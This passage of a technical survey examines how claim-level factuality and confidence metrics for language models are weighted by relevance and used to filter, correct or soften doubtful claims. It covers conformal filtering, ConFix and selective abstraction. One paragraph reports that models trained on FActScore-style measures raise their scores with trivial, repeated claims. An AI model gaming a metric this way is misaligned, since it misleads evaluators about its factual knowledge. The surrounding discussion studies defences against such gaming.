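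In the same study, whether the model looks underconfident or overconfident can depend on how unresolved claims are counted. The evidence supported 83 of 100 biographical claims, contradicted five and left 12 unresolved. Of the 88 resolved claims, 94% were true and the mean confidence was 0.91, so the model looks slightly underconfident. If the unresolved claims count as false, as unsupported claims do in VeriScore, only 83% of the 100 claims are true. The model then looks overconfident unless its average confidence in those 12 claims was below about 0.2. The AUROC on the resolved claims was 0.884, but changing one label could move it a lot because only five claims were false.

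Wrong labels can also lead to a bad threshold. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests a program that filters claims in image descriptions, using labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate within 10%. When the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, there were more apparent errors, so the program became much stricter. The real error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but the program abstained in 77% of cases instead of 25%. Systematic mistakes could have the opposite effect. If a grader regularly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the threshold can be too low, and the program will exceed its error limit.

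## How relevance to the question should count

Even when every claim is labelled correctly, a score that counts all claims equally can hide a decisive error. The Eiffel Tower answer scores 0.75 despite giving the wrong opening year. If the model added 16 more true facts about the tower, the score would rise to 19/20 = 0.95, although the person who asked would be no better off. The average confidence would probably rise too, because models tend to be confident about familiar background.

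### One false fact in a long answer

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a score misses when it weights all claims equally. They built VITALERRORS from 6,733 questions in six existing datasets: 3,000 with a single answer, as in a quiz, and 3,733 open-ended ones, such as requests for biographies. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph and then wrote two altered versions. One leaves out the most important piece of information and the other falsifies it, with as few other changes as possible. For a question about which tribe Geronimo led, the falsified answer calls him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache, but still mentions later in the same sentence that he belonged to the Chiricahua Apache.

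GPT-4o also split the answers into claims, labelled each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" to the question, and checked the claims against documents from the original datasets. The labelling prompt includes an instruction to ignore whether a claim is true, so a wrong answer to the question still counts as vital. Vital precision is FActScore computed on the vital claims alone. The table gives both scores in percent, along with the share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim.

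| Questions | Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| | Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| | Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| | Vital precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| | Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |

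On single-answer questions, falsifying the key fact lowered vital precision four times as much as FActScore. Both drops correspond to roughly one more unsupported claim per answer, but each error lowers vital precision more because it averages over only about four vital claims per answer, while FActScore averages over all 22. Averaging over fewer claims also makes vital precision vary more from one answer to the next, by a factor of about 2.3 if errors in different claims are independent. Vital precision is therefore probably less than twice as good as FActScore at telling a falsified answer from a normal one.

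The gain was small on open-ended questions, where vital precision fell by 7.3 points and FActScore by 4.8. GPT-4o labelled 11 of the 29 claims in an average open-ended answer as vital. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography.

Flagging every answer with an unsupported vital claim catches most of the falsified single-answer responses, but it also flags 45% of the unaltered ones. Some flags on unaltered responses are probably right, since GPT-4o doesn't know every answer. Others may come from incomplete documents or mistakes in checking. If the published precision is an average over answers, about 60% of the vital claims in the flagged unaltered responses lacked support, so a single unsupported detail doesn't explain most of these flags.

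The importance labels are uncertain. GPT-4o chose both which fact to falsify and which claims were vital, so the two choices were likely to agree, and the paper reports no human check of the labels. A claim's label can also change when the other claims do. In the original answer to a question about who wrote the song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", GPT-4o labelled the song's release in 1987 "less important", but in the version without the songwriters' names it labelled the same claim "okay". In the falsified version, the label for the claim that the duo wrote the song specifically for Whitney Houston changed from "okay" to "vital".

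Precision doesn't detect omissions, even when claims are weighted by relevance. Removing the key fact left both precision measures almost unchanged, and it made flags slightly less common because fewer vital claims remained that could be wrong. To find omissions, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o use the source documents to list the facts that a good answer should contain. The share of vital facts present in single-answer responses fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the key fact was missing. Claim-level confidence doesn't detect omissions either, because a program can only score claims that the model made.

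### Raising a score with trivial claims

A model can also exploit equal weights by repeating obvious claims. In an example from *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT is prompted to restate an obvious fact about the footballer Adil Rami in different words. It answers that he is a professional football player, is part of a squad and plays in a league. Models trained to write such text easily exceeded 80% on measures such as FActScore without conveying any substantial knowledge. An average of confidence scores can be inflated in the same way, since almost every sampled answer about a footballer would support these claims.

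Their remedy, CORE, selects claims before a program checks them. It works in three steps:

1. The user or a language model writes a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost any subject of the same kind. For biographies, these might be that the person exists, breathes and is famous.
2. A model estimates the probability $p(c \mid h)$ of each claim $c$ given each statement $h$ in the list. The claim's weight is its surprise value:

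$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\bigl[-\ln p(c \mid h)\bigr]$$

3. The program selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. Most of the selected claims must also follow from the text they came from, which limits errors in splitting.

Suppose the model gives "Rami has a job" a probability of 0.98 for any famous person and "Rami played for AC Milan" a probability of 0.001. Their weights are then 0.02 and 6.9. In the experiments, the program also excludes any claim that follows directly from the list, which removes repetitions because two paraphrases entail each other.

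CORE also prevents a model from earning half credit by asserting every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed on heads and on tails, scoring the two halves separately would count one as true. CORE instead selects the combined claim, which is false, when it is more surprising than its parts together.

However, a surprising claim isn't necessarily relevant. CORE would keep the claim that the Eiffel Tower is named after Gustave Eiffel, because few towers are, even though this doesn't help anyone who wants to know what year the tower opened. The paper therefore includes an optional relevance factor, a yes-or-no judgement by a language model. The judgement applies to the sentence a claim comes from, so background in the same sentence as the answer would still pass.

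Jiang and colleagues tested whether uninformative and repetitive text still raised the scores. They didn't use human ratings of factual precision, which they consider hard to obtain reliably. According to the paper, adding CORE made several popular metrics much more robust across a wide range of subjects.

### Discounting the target or weighting both sides

VITALERRORS and CORE are both about measuring correctness. Calibration compares correctness with confidence, so relevance can be applied to correctness, confidence or both. F-ECE, the calibration error of Yuan and colleagues, uses relevance to lower only the target, so the Eiffel Tower answer's confidence of 0.85 is compared with a target of 0.10.

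The alternative is to use relevance as a normalised weight on both sides:

$$\text{conf}_i = \frac{\sum_j \text{rel}_i^j\,\text{conf}_i^j}{\sum_j \text{rel}_i^j}, \qquad \text{corr}_i = \frac{\sum_j \text{rel}_i^j\,\text{corr}_i^j}{\sum_j \text{rel}_i^j}$$

The relevance scores in the example are 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.4. The weighted confidence is (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 1.4 = 0.70, and the weighted correctness is (0 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 1.4 = 0.29. The answer still looks overconfident, but by 0.41 instead of 0.75.

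The next table applies both methods to this answer and to three variations. Each cell gives the confidence, then the value it should match.

| Answer | Discounted target | Normalised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer, with the wrong year | 0.85 and 0.10 | 0.70 and 0.29 |
| Right year, all four claims held with confidence 1.0 | 1.00 and 0.35 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| No year, three background claims held with confidence 1.0 | 1.00 and 0.13 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
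| Two fully relevant claims, one false with confidence 1.0 and one true with confidence 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The second row shows a serious problem with F-ECE. The model is certain of four true claims, so its confidence couldn't be better, but the gap is 0.65. Whenever a model is certain of claims that are all true, the gap is 1 minus their mean relevance. To close the gap on each claim, the model would have to be only 20% confident that the tower stands in Paris.

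With both methods, opposite errors still cancel within an answer, as the last row shows. F-ECE can therefore be zero even when the confidence in every fact is as wrong as possible.

Comparing confidence with truth before averaging avoids both problems. For instance, the Brier score can give each claim's squared error a weight equal to its relevance:

$$\text{Weighted Brier} = \frac{\sum_j \text{rel}_j\,(\text{conf}_j - \text{corr}_j)^2}{\sum_j \text{rel}_j}$$

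This is 0 for the second row of the table and 1, the worst possible value, for the last. For the original answer it is (0.360 + 0 + 0.001 + 0.001) / 1.4 = 0.26, compared with 0.095 when all claims count equally. Stating the honest probability still gives the best expected score for each claim, as long as the weight doesn't depend on the stated confidence or on whether the claim turns out to be true. Relevance changes how much an error counts, but a confidence of 0.8 still means an 80% chance that the claim is true.

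One argument for the discount, though, is that it lowers the target when the whole answer misses the point. Normalised weights can't do this because they only compare claims within the same answer. In the third row of the table, the model doesn't give a year, yet its correctness is 1.00. The discounted target is 0.13, which is closer to what the person who asked would think of the answer. The discount also lowers the target when a model surrounds a correct answer with filler.

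Yuan and colleagues want confidence to reflect a fact's significance and appropriateness in context. This makes sense if confidence means the chance that a claim is both true and a useful part of the answer. But their printed instruction mentions only accuracy, so a model that follows it perfectly will look overconfident whenever it includes background. Researchers could instead report the claims' mean relevance separately from confidence. The mean would be 0.35 for the four Eiffel Tower claims and 0.13 without the claim that gives the year, so readers could still see filler and evasion.

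### Who sets the weights

The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of formula. Here are the results for the original Eiffel Tower answer under four schemes, with the same weights for correctness and confidence:

| Weights | Correctness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 for the year, 1 for each other claim | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Relevance scores from the example | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
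| Only the year | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Wanner and colleagues leave open what the right values are. They also tried weights that decrease steadily from the most important claim to the least, but this separated the altered answers from the originals less clearly than flagging did. They think it is rarely true that each claim matters strictly more than the next.

A language model usually assigns the weights. Yuan and colleagues relied on SAFE and report no human check of the relevance scores. In a small test by Song and colleagues, SAFE's relevance check was unreliable.

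Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, separate relevance from salience, which is how central a fact is to the subject regardless of the question. A language model rates both from 1 to 5. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, the relevance $\tilde r_k$ and salience $\tilde s_k$ of fact $f_k$ give its importance:

$$\text{imp}(f_k) = \alpha\,\tilde r_k + \beta\,\tilde s_k$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between relevance and salience. Suppose a judge rates the opening year 5 for relevance and 4 for salience, and the location 2 for relevance and 5 for salience. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the year's importance is 0.88 and the location's is 0.63, which is much too high for someone who only wants the year. Giving salience this much weight may suit a request for a biography, where the question gives little guidance on what to include, better than a question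 with one answer.

These weights apply to facts from retrieved documents and are used to calculate weighted recall, which is the total importance of the facts an answer covers divided by the total importance of all the reference facts. Models covered highly important facts better than the full set of relevant facts. With equal weights, the six models covered 3.0% to 10.9% of the reference facts for biographies. But the retrieval probably missed a lot of evidence, because the documents supported at most 14.1% of the claims in those biographies, far less than in other studies.

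*MAD-Fact* weights a claim by how many of three reference answers, from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus, contain it. The weight is 4 if all three do, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. A claim that appears in none of them would presumably get 1 or 0. This is a problem for precision, because a false claim about the main point is unlikely to appear in the reference answers and so gets little weight.

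Suppose all three models say that the tower opened in 1889 and stands in Paris, while one mentions its material and one mentions its name. In the Eiffel Tower answer, the true claims about location, material and name then get weights of 4, 2 and 2. If the false year gets 1, weighted precision is 8/9 = 0.89, higher than the 0.75 with equal weights. Weighted recall is 8/12 = 0.67, lower than the 0.75 when the four reference claims count equally, because the missing claim about 1889 has a weight of 4.

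*MAD-Fact* checks its weighted F1 against human judgement. Two people with undergraduate degrees rated answers to 50 questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.701 with the weighted F1. The published p-value of 0.036 corresponds to about nine data points, so the correlation is probably between the average scores of the nine models tested, not between individual answers. The check doesn't compare the human ratings with an unweighted score, so it can't show that the weights helped.

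The three grades in *Judge Like Human Examiners* have some support from educational research, which found that small whole-number weights distinguish the parts of an exam answer well enough. A language model splits a reference answer into points, weights them, and decides whether a response covers each point fully, partly or not at all. A response that contradicts a point incurs a separate penalty. The Eiffel Tower answer would score 3 out of 6 for coverage whether it omitted the year or got it wrong, but only the wrong year would incur the penalty.

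On all ten tasks tested, this method matched a ranking of responses more closely than a checklist of yes-or-no questions did. But the ranking in the main results came from GPT-4o rather than people, and the researchers selected responses that were ranked far apart, which makes them easier to order. The methods also differ in more than their weights. For example, the checklist is based only on the question, while this method's scoring points come from a reference answer.

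### Relevance inside a confidence score

All the weights in the previous part apply to measures of correctness, whereas *AGSC* uses a form of relevance to estimate confidence. When the samples neither support nor contradict a sentence, it tries to determine whether the sentence is doubtful or irrelevant.

The method samples five answers and scores the first. For each sentence in it, an NLI model estimates the probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction against each of the other four answers, and a program averages them. If neutral isn't the most likely result, the program scores the sentence by contrasted entailment, as LUQ does. If neutral is the most likely, the program looks at the gap between the average probabilities of entailment and contradiction. With a gap above 0.1, it splits the sentence into claims and scores those. With a smaller gap, it treats the sentence as irrelevant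 and skips it. Some invented values show how the rule works:

| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Gap | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | not needed | scores the whole sentence |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | splits the sentence into claims |
| 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | skips the sentence |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | skips the sentence |

The rule judges a sentence's relevance by comparing it with the other answers, never with the question. A sentence counts as irrelevant if the other answers don't clearly support or contradict it, which is also typical of invented details. If the model makes up an award that no other sample mentions, the program may skip it, even though absence from the samples is some evidence that a claim is false. The last row is worse, because the program discards the sentence even though the samples disagree with each other.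 The paper acknowledges that the method can skip hallucinated content, particularly in medicine and law, where a general NLI model may misclassify a contradiction as neutral.

Despite this, skipping and splitting improved the results. With GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation between uncertainty and FActScore on biographies was −0.708, where −1 would be perfect. It was −0.512 without the rule and −0.540 when sentences were given an uncertainty of 0.5 instead of being skipped. On LongFact, the corresponding correlations were −0.370, −0.292 and −0.201. One possible reason is that contrasted entailment is unreliable for a sentence that the samples don't address. *AGSC* also did better than LUQ-Atomic, which splits every sentence, for all three models on both datasets, and took about 60% less time.

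The second part of the method is supposed to give more weight to the main themes of an answer. A program groups sentences and claims by meaning, and each unit $h$ can belong partly to several groups. Its share in group $k$ is $\gamma_{h,k}$, and its shares add up to 1. The mass of a group, $M_k$, is the sum of these shares over all units in the answer. The program averages uncertainty $U(h)$ within each group and then weights the groups by mass. But with the published formulas, the weights cancel:

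$$\sum_k \frac{M_k}{\sum_j M_j}\cdot\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\,U(h) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_h U(h)\sum_k \gamma_{h,k} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_h U(h)$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of units, which is also the total mass of the groups. The result is the plain mean, whatever the groups are. But the paper reports that removing the grouping weakened the correlation on LongFact from −0.370 to −0.204, and that assigning each unit to only one group weakened it on biographies from −0.708 to −0.531. Under the formulas, the second change should have had no effect, so the program must differ from the published description. It is unclear what produced these gains.

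The comparison with FActScore also limits what the experiments can show about relevance, because FActScore counts all claims equally. A better correlation means that the method predicts the share of true claims more accurately, but not that it gives more weight to claims that answer the question.

Duan and colleagues (2024) use "relevance" in yet another sense in SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance). SAR gives more weight to the uncertainty of words that contribute more to an answer's meaning. In "It opened in 1887", removing the year would change the meaning much more than removing "It", so uncertainty about the year counts for more. This addresses uncertainty that comes only from the choice between equivalent wordings. But "Paris" would also get a high weight in "It stands in Paris", even though the location doesn't answer the question. In *AGSC*'s comparison, SAR correlated more strongly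 with FActScore than LUQ did in four of six combinations of model and dataset, but less strongly than *AGSC* did in all six.

The studies therefore differ both in what they mean by relevance and in what they test:

| Study | What increases a claim's weight | What the study tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues | answering the question directly | correctness metric |
| Jiang and colleagues (CORE) | being surprising, and optionally relevant | correctness metric |
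| Jafari and colleagues | relevance to the question and salience | correctness metric (recall) |
| *MAD-Fact* | appearing in more reference answers | correctness metric |
| *Judge Like Human Examiners* | importance within a reference answer | answer quality |
| Yuan and colleagues | relevance to the question, in the target only | calibration of confidence |
| *AGSC* | clear support or contradiction in other samples, and belonging to a main theme | confidence as a predictor of FActScore |
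| Duan and colleagues (SAR) | contribution to the answer's meaning, word by word | confidence |

The best evidence for weighting by relevance to the question comes from VITALERRORS, which tests a correctness metric on questions with a single answer. It doesn't show that weighted confidence scores would detect the same errors. Weighting can make a low score for the main claim more visible, but a model may be just as confident in a false main claim as in a true one, and weighting doesn't correct that score.

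Relevance can also be useful without being part of any average. If a false claim does harm in proportion to its relevance, the expected harm from leaving a claim unchecked is

$$\text{rel}_j \times (1 - \text{conf}_j)$$

For the Eiffel Tower answer, this is 0.4 for the year, 0 for the location and 0.01 each for the material and the name, so a reader with time for only one check should look up the year. The calculation requires a confidence score that measures only how likely a claim is to be true. If the score also included relevance, background claims would get low scores for being background, and a program would treat them as doubtful.

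## Dropping, correcting or softening doubtful claims

A score for each claim lets a program edit an answer, while a single score for the whole answer only lets it accept or refuse the answer. Editing is a practical test of the scores, because a bad score makes the program either keep a false claim or remove a true one.

### Removing claims with low scores

The simplest edit is deletion. Jiang and colleagues, whose graph method scores claims by how central they are among sampled answers, call their version uncertainty-aware decoding:

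1. The model answers the question several times, and a language model turns the answers into one list of claims without duplicates.
2. A program scores each claim and discards those below a threshold.
3. A language model writes the remaining claims up as a paragraph.

The test used biographies of 180 people, with five answers sampled from GPT-3.5 for each. With the same number of claims, the edited biographies had up to 18% higher factuality than the model's ordinary ones. The program can delete claims without shortening the text because the five answers together contain more claims than any one of them. Taking claims only from the first answer gave shorter biographies but a higher peak accuracy.

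Finer scores also helped, because closeness breaks ties between claims with equal support and the operator can then set a stricter threshold. When 95% of the remaining claims had to be true, filtering by closeness kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative.

Bouchard and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to all five of their models. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lower-scored half of the claims raised the share of true ones from 0.72 to about 0.90. Out of every 100 claims, the filter therefore removed about 23 of the 28 false ones and about 27 of the 72 true ones.

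Some of this gain may come from removing weak answers entirely rather than finding errors within answers. In the earlier example of two biographies, deleting the lower-scored half of the claims removes everything about the obscure person and raises the share of true claims from 0.65 to 0.90. Using a whole-answer score to decide to refuse that biography could have had the same effect. Bouchard and colleagues probably set one threshold for the claims from all biographies. If so, part of their improvement could have come from removing most or all of the claims in weak biographies.

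### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Deleting half of the claims is an arbitrary rule. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold so that a known share of filtered answers contains no false claim at all. Their method, conformal factuality, adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to limit how often a program is wrong. It works as follows:

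1. People label every claim in $n$ answers as true or false.
2. For each answer $i$, a program finds $r_i$, the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, $r_i$ is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if there is none.
3. The operator picks an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$. The program sorts the values of $r_i$ and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

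Suppose nine labelled answers have $r$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the operator accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is 0.7. A new answer also has an $r$ value, which nobody knows. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. In eight of these places it is no higher than 0.7, and the filter then removes every false claim. In general, if there are no ties,

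$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The lower limit holds for any scores, even random ones, but bad scores make the filter remove more true claims. The probability is an average over questions and over possible sets of labelled answers, so the chance for one question may be much lower. A claim counts as true here if the labellers accepted it. The new questions and answers must also be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source and nothing distinguishes old from new.

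Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets: biographies, questions that people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. They accepted subjective claims but not unverifiable ones. They scored each claim by counting how many of five further samples contained it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

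Before filtering, only about 25% of the biographies were free of unacceptable claims. The filter could raise this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For the Google questions and the mathematics problems, around 75% of the answers were free of unacceptable claims before filtering. Raising this by about 15 percentage points required removing a quarter of the claims from the Google answers but only a tenth from the mathematics answers.

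To check the guarantee, they split each dataset in half 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The results averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers, but an operator who labels 25 answers once and aims for 80% could still easily end up several points below the target.

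Deletion can also change what an answer means. When a prompt did not make clear which John Estes it referred to, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and wrote that it needed more information. The filtered answer described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. Nothing in it was false, but it no longer showed the reader that the name was ambiguous.

### A true answer that misses the question

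The Eiffel Tower answer shows the cost of deletion more starkly. The wrong opening year has a confidence of 0.6, the location 1.0, and the material and the name 0.9 each. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, these are the possible results:

| Threshold | Claims left | Free of false claims | Gives the opening year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all four | no | yes, but the wrong one |
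| 0.7 | location, material, name | yes | no |
| 0.95 | location | yes | no |
| 1.0 | none | yes, by convention | no |

Conformal factuality counts the result at 0.7 as a success, although it doesn't answer the question. No other threshold helps, because the right year isn't in the answer. Adding claims from the other samples, as Jiang and colleagues do, doesn't help either. The claim about 1889 scores only 0.4, so any threshold low enough to keep it also keeps the one about 1887.

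*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that expose this problem. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.) The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left. Sufficient correctness is the share with enough correct information to work out the answer to the question. A conditional version includes only answers that were sufficiently correct before filtering, so it measures only the damage done by the filter. The filtered Eiffel Tower answer would count towards the non-empty rate but not towards sufficient correctness. The conditional version would leave it out, because the original answer didn't contain the right year.

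In these experiments, models received a document with enough information to answer each question. The scores came from a language model's rating of each claim or from an NLI model that compared the claim with the document. The NLI scores were therefore closer to fact-checking results than to confidence scores. They performed at least as well as the language models' ratings and required far less computation. Even with the document available, the filter kept few true claims at high target levels and often returned empty or uninformative answers.

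### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

Chen and colleagues also tested cases where the labelled examples don't resemble the new answers. In one experiment, they filtered Qwen3 4B's answers using a threshold set on the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. The share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was significant on mathematics. Some NLI scores still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and they did not reliably do so with other models.

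In another experiment, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. As this share rose, the proportion of answers without a false claim dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples as well brought the proportion back up to the target, but made the threshold so strict that many more answers ended up empty.

These results don't contradict the theorem, because both experiments break its assumption. The second is also a severe test, since the researchers kept only falsehoods that a language model rated as ones it might have produced. The first reflects a more ordinary situation, in which an operator replaces the model without labelling new answers and so can't rely on the old threshold.

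### Filters that keep more of the answer

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of the original filter, which can fail more often on some topics than on others and removes too many claims. On biographies by GPT-3.5, the original filter's error rate varied with how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The new filter's threshold depends on features of the question and answer, so the guarantee can hold separately for each group of questions that the operator specifies in advance. In the paper's test, the new filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about rarely viewed ones, and its error rate stayed close to the target throughout.

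To remove fewer true claims, researchers trained a program to combine four existing confidence scores so that as many claims as possible were kept. On medical questions with a target of 90%, the combined score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% when the only score was the share of samples that supported a claim.

Most of each answer still disappeared, so they also let the target vary. The program predicts what level of reliability is possible if it keeps at least 70% of the claims, and it reports that level to the reader. In one example, GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A filter with a target of 90% removed nearly everything. The adaptive filter kept almost the whole answer, with a stated 63% chance that it contained no false claim. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual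 frequencies well. (GPT-3.5 produced the labels by comparing claims with reference answers, so "false" here means unsupported by the reference.)

For biographies, where the scores were less informative, the main experiments allowed up to three false claims per answer. That limit could be acceptable for holiday suggestions but would be too loose for medical advice.

Cherian and colleagues measure usefulness by the number of claims kept, regardless of their relevance. The filtered Eiffel Tower answer keeps three of four claims, or 75%, so it meets the 70% requirement without giving a year. By the relevance scores given earlier, it keeps only 0.4 / 1.4 = 29% of the total relevance. If the requirement were 70% of the relevance, the program would have to keep the year and report a lower probability. The reader would then get an answer to the question, with a warning that it may be wrong. The method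 can work with other measures of usefulness, but the experiments didn't include one based on relevance.

### Correcting doubtful claims with confident ones

A filter can't supply the right year. ConFix, the self-correction method of Yuan and colleagues, tries to repair doubtful claims using the rest of the answer, without looking anything up:

1. The program scores all the claims and calculates their mean confidence. Claims below the mean are doubtful, and the others serve as references.
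2. The model picks out the key details of each doubtful claim, such as a date or a name. It then revises only those details in light of the references, or replies that there is no error.
3. The program scores the revised claim and accepts it if its confidence has risen. Otherwise it tries again, up to a fixed number of times, and then leaves the claim unchanged.

If the threshold is the mean score, at least one claim falls below it unless all the scores are equal. This happens even when every claim is nearly certain.

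In the Eiffel Tower answer, the mean confidence is 0.85, so only the year, at 0.6, is doubtful. The references give the tower's location, material and name, none of which helps determine when it opened. The model might still change 1887 to 1889 from memory. But if the scores come from the ten samples, 1889 scores only 0.4, so the program rejects the correction.

Yuan and colleagues tested ConFix on five models from 2023. The table shows the share of errors each model detected and GPT-4's verdicts on the revisions.

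| Model | Errors detected | Revisions | Improved | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 108 | 46.3% | 24.1% | 29.6% |
| Vicuna 7b | 0.15% | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13b | 8.5% | 83 | 49.4% | 28.9% | 21.7% |
| Llama 2 7b | 13.4% | 207 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 80.7% |
| Llama 2 13b | 30.6% | 418 | 53.3% | 19.6% | 27.1% |

The models missed most of the errors. Vicuna 7b made only two revisions, too few for its percentages to mean much. Among the other models, all but Llama 2 7b made revisions that were about twice as likely to help as to harm. Across all five models, the percentages correspond to about 329 revisions that helped and 330 that harmed.

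Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure of Llama 2 7b to poor calibration. This may be part of the reason, since the method depends on the model being more confident in true claims than in false ones. But the calibration figures alone don't explain such a large difference. With stated confidence on the ASQA questions, the relevance-weighted calibration error was 0.261 for Llama 2 7b and 0.240 for Llama 2 13b, whose revisions mostly helped. The smaller model may also have been worse at revising.

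### Replacing a detail with a broader statement

Part of a doubtful claim is often correct. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system, although others had done so nearly two decades earlier. The statement would have been true without the words "very first". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) use this example in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* to introduce selective abstraction, which replaces doubtful details with less specific ones.

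The method first has the model split its answer into claims and state a confidence for each. For every claim below a threshold $\theta$, the model writes a sequence of increasingly general versions, $a^{(0)}, a^{(1)}, a^{(2)}, \dots$, starting with the original and ending with no claim at all. It then states its confidence $\kappa$ in each version. The program picks the most specific version that passes the threshold:

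$$j^* = \min\{\,j \ge 0 : \kappa(a^{(j)}) > \theta\,\}$$

Finally, the model combines the selected versions into a new text.

For the Eiffel Tower, the sequence might be "opened in 1887", "opened in the late 1880s" and "opened in the nineteenth century". Six samples gave 1887 and four gave 1889, so all ten support the second version. If the model's stated confidence reflects this, a threshold of 0.7 changes the year to "the late 1880s". That is true and partly answers the question, whereas deleting the claim would have removed the date entirely.

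A vague answer is easier to get right, so a fair comparison has to take lost detail into account. Goren and colleagues measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all entities of the relevant type and $\mathcal{E}_c$ is the subset that fits the claim, then

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log|\mathcal{E}|}$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39, and "born in England" has 0.28. Replacing the city with the country keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose. Like surprise value in CORE, this measure does not depend on the question, so a distinctive but irrelevant detail scores highly.

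The experiments used 183 biography prompts and 76 questions from LongFact. For each method, the researchers varied the threshold and plotted risk (the share of remaining claims that Wikipedia doesn't support) against the share of information kept. The table gives the area under this curve, multiplied by 100; lower is better. Each pair of figures covers only the range that both methods reached, so the figures can be used to compare deletion with softening, but not to compare models.

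| Model | Biographies, deletion | Biographies, softening | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Softening did better in all ten comparisons, by 21% on average for biographies and 13% for LongFact. The largest improvement was about 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

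The measure of risk probably favours softening somewhat. Suppose deletion leaves four detailed claims and softening leaves eight vaguer ones, with the same total information and one false claim in each answer. The risk is then 1/4 for deletion and 1/8 for softening, although the reader meets the same number of errors. When Goren and colleagues had people and language models compare softened answers with the originals, the judges generally preferred the softened ones. This suggests that the loss of detail is acceptable, but it doesn't show whether softening is better than deletion.

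Working claim by claim seems to matter more than the sequence of versions. The full method's advantage over rewriting each doubtful claim in one step was only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact, and for gpt-oss-120b on biographies the one-step method was slightly better. When the model revised its whole answer at once, risk was 11 percentage points higher on biographies and 4 points higher on LongFact than with selective abstraction at the same level of retained information. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model checks its own answer and then corrects it, did worse still, with gaps of 16 and 21 points. Correction without an outside source therefore remains difficult for newer models too.

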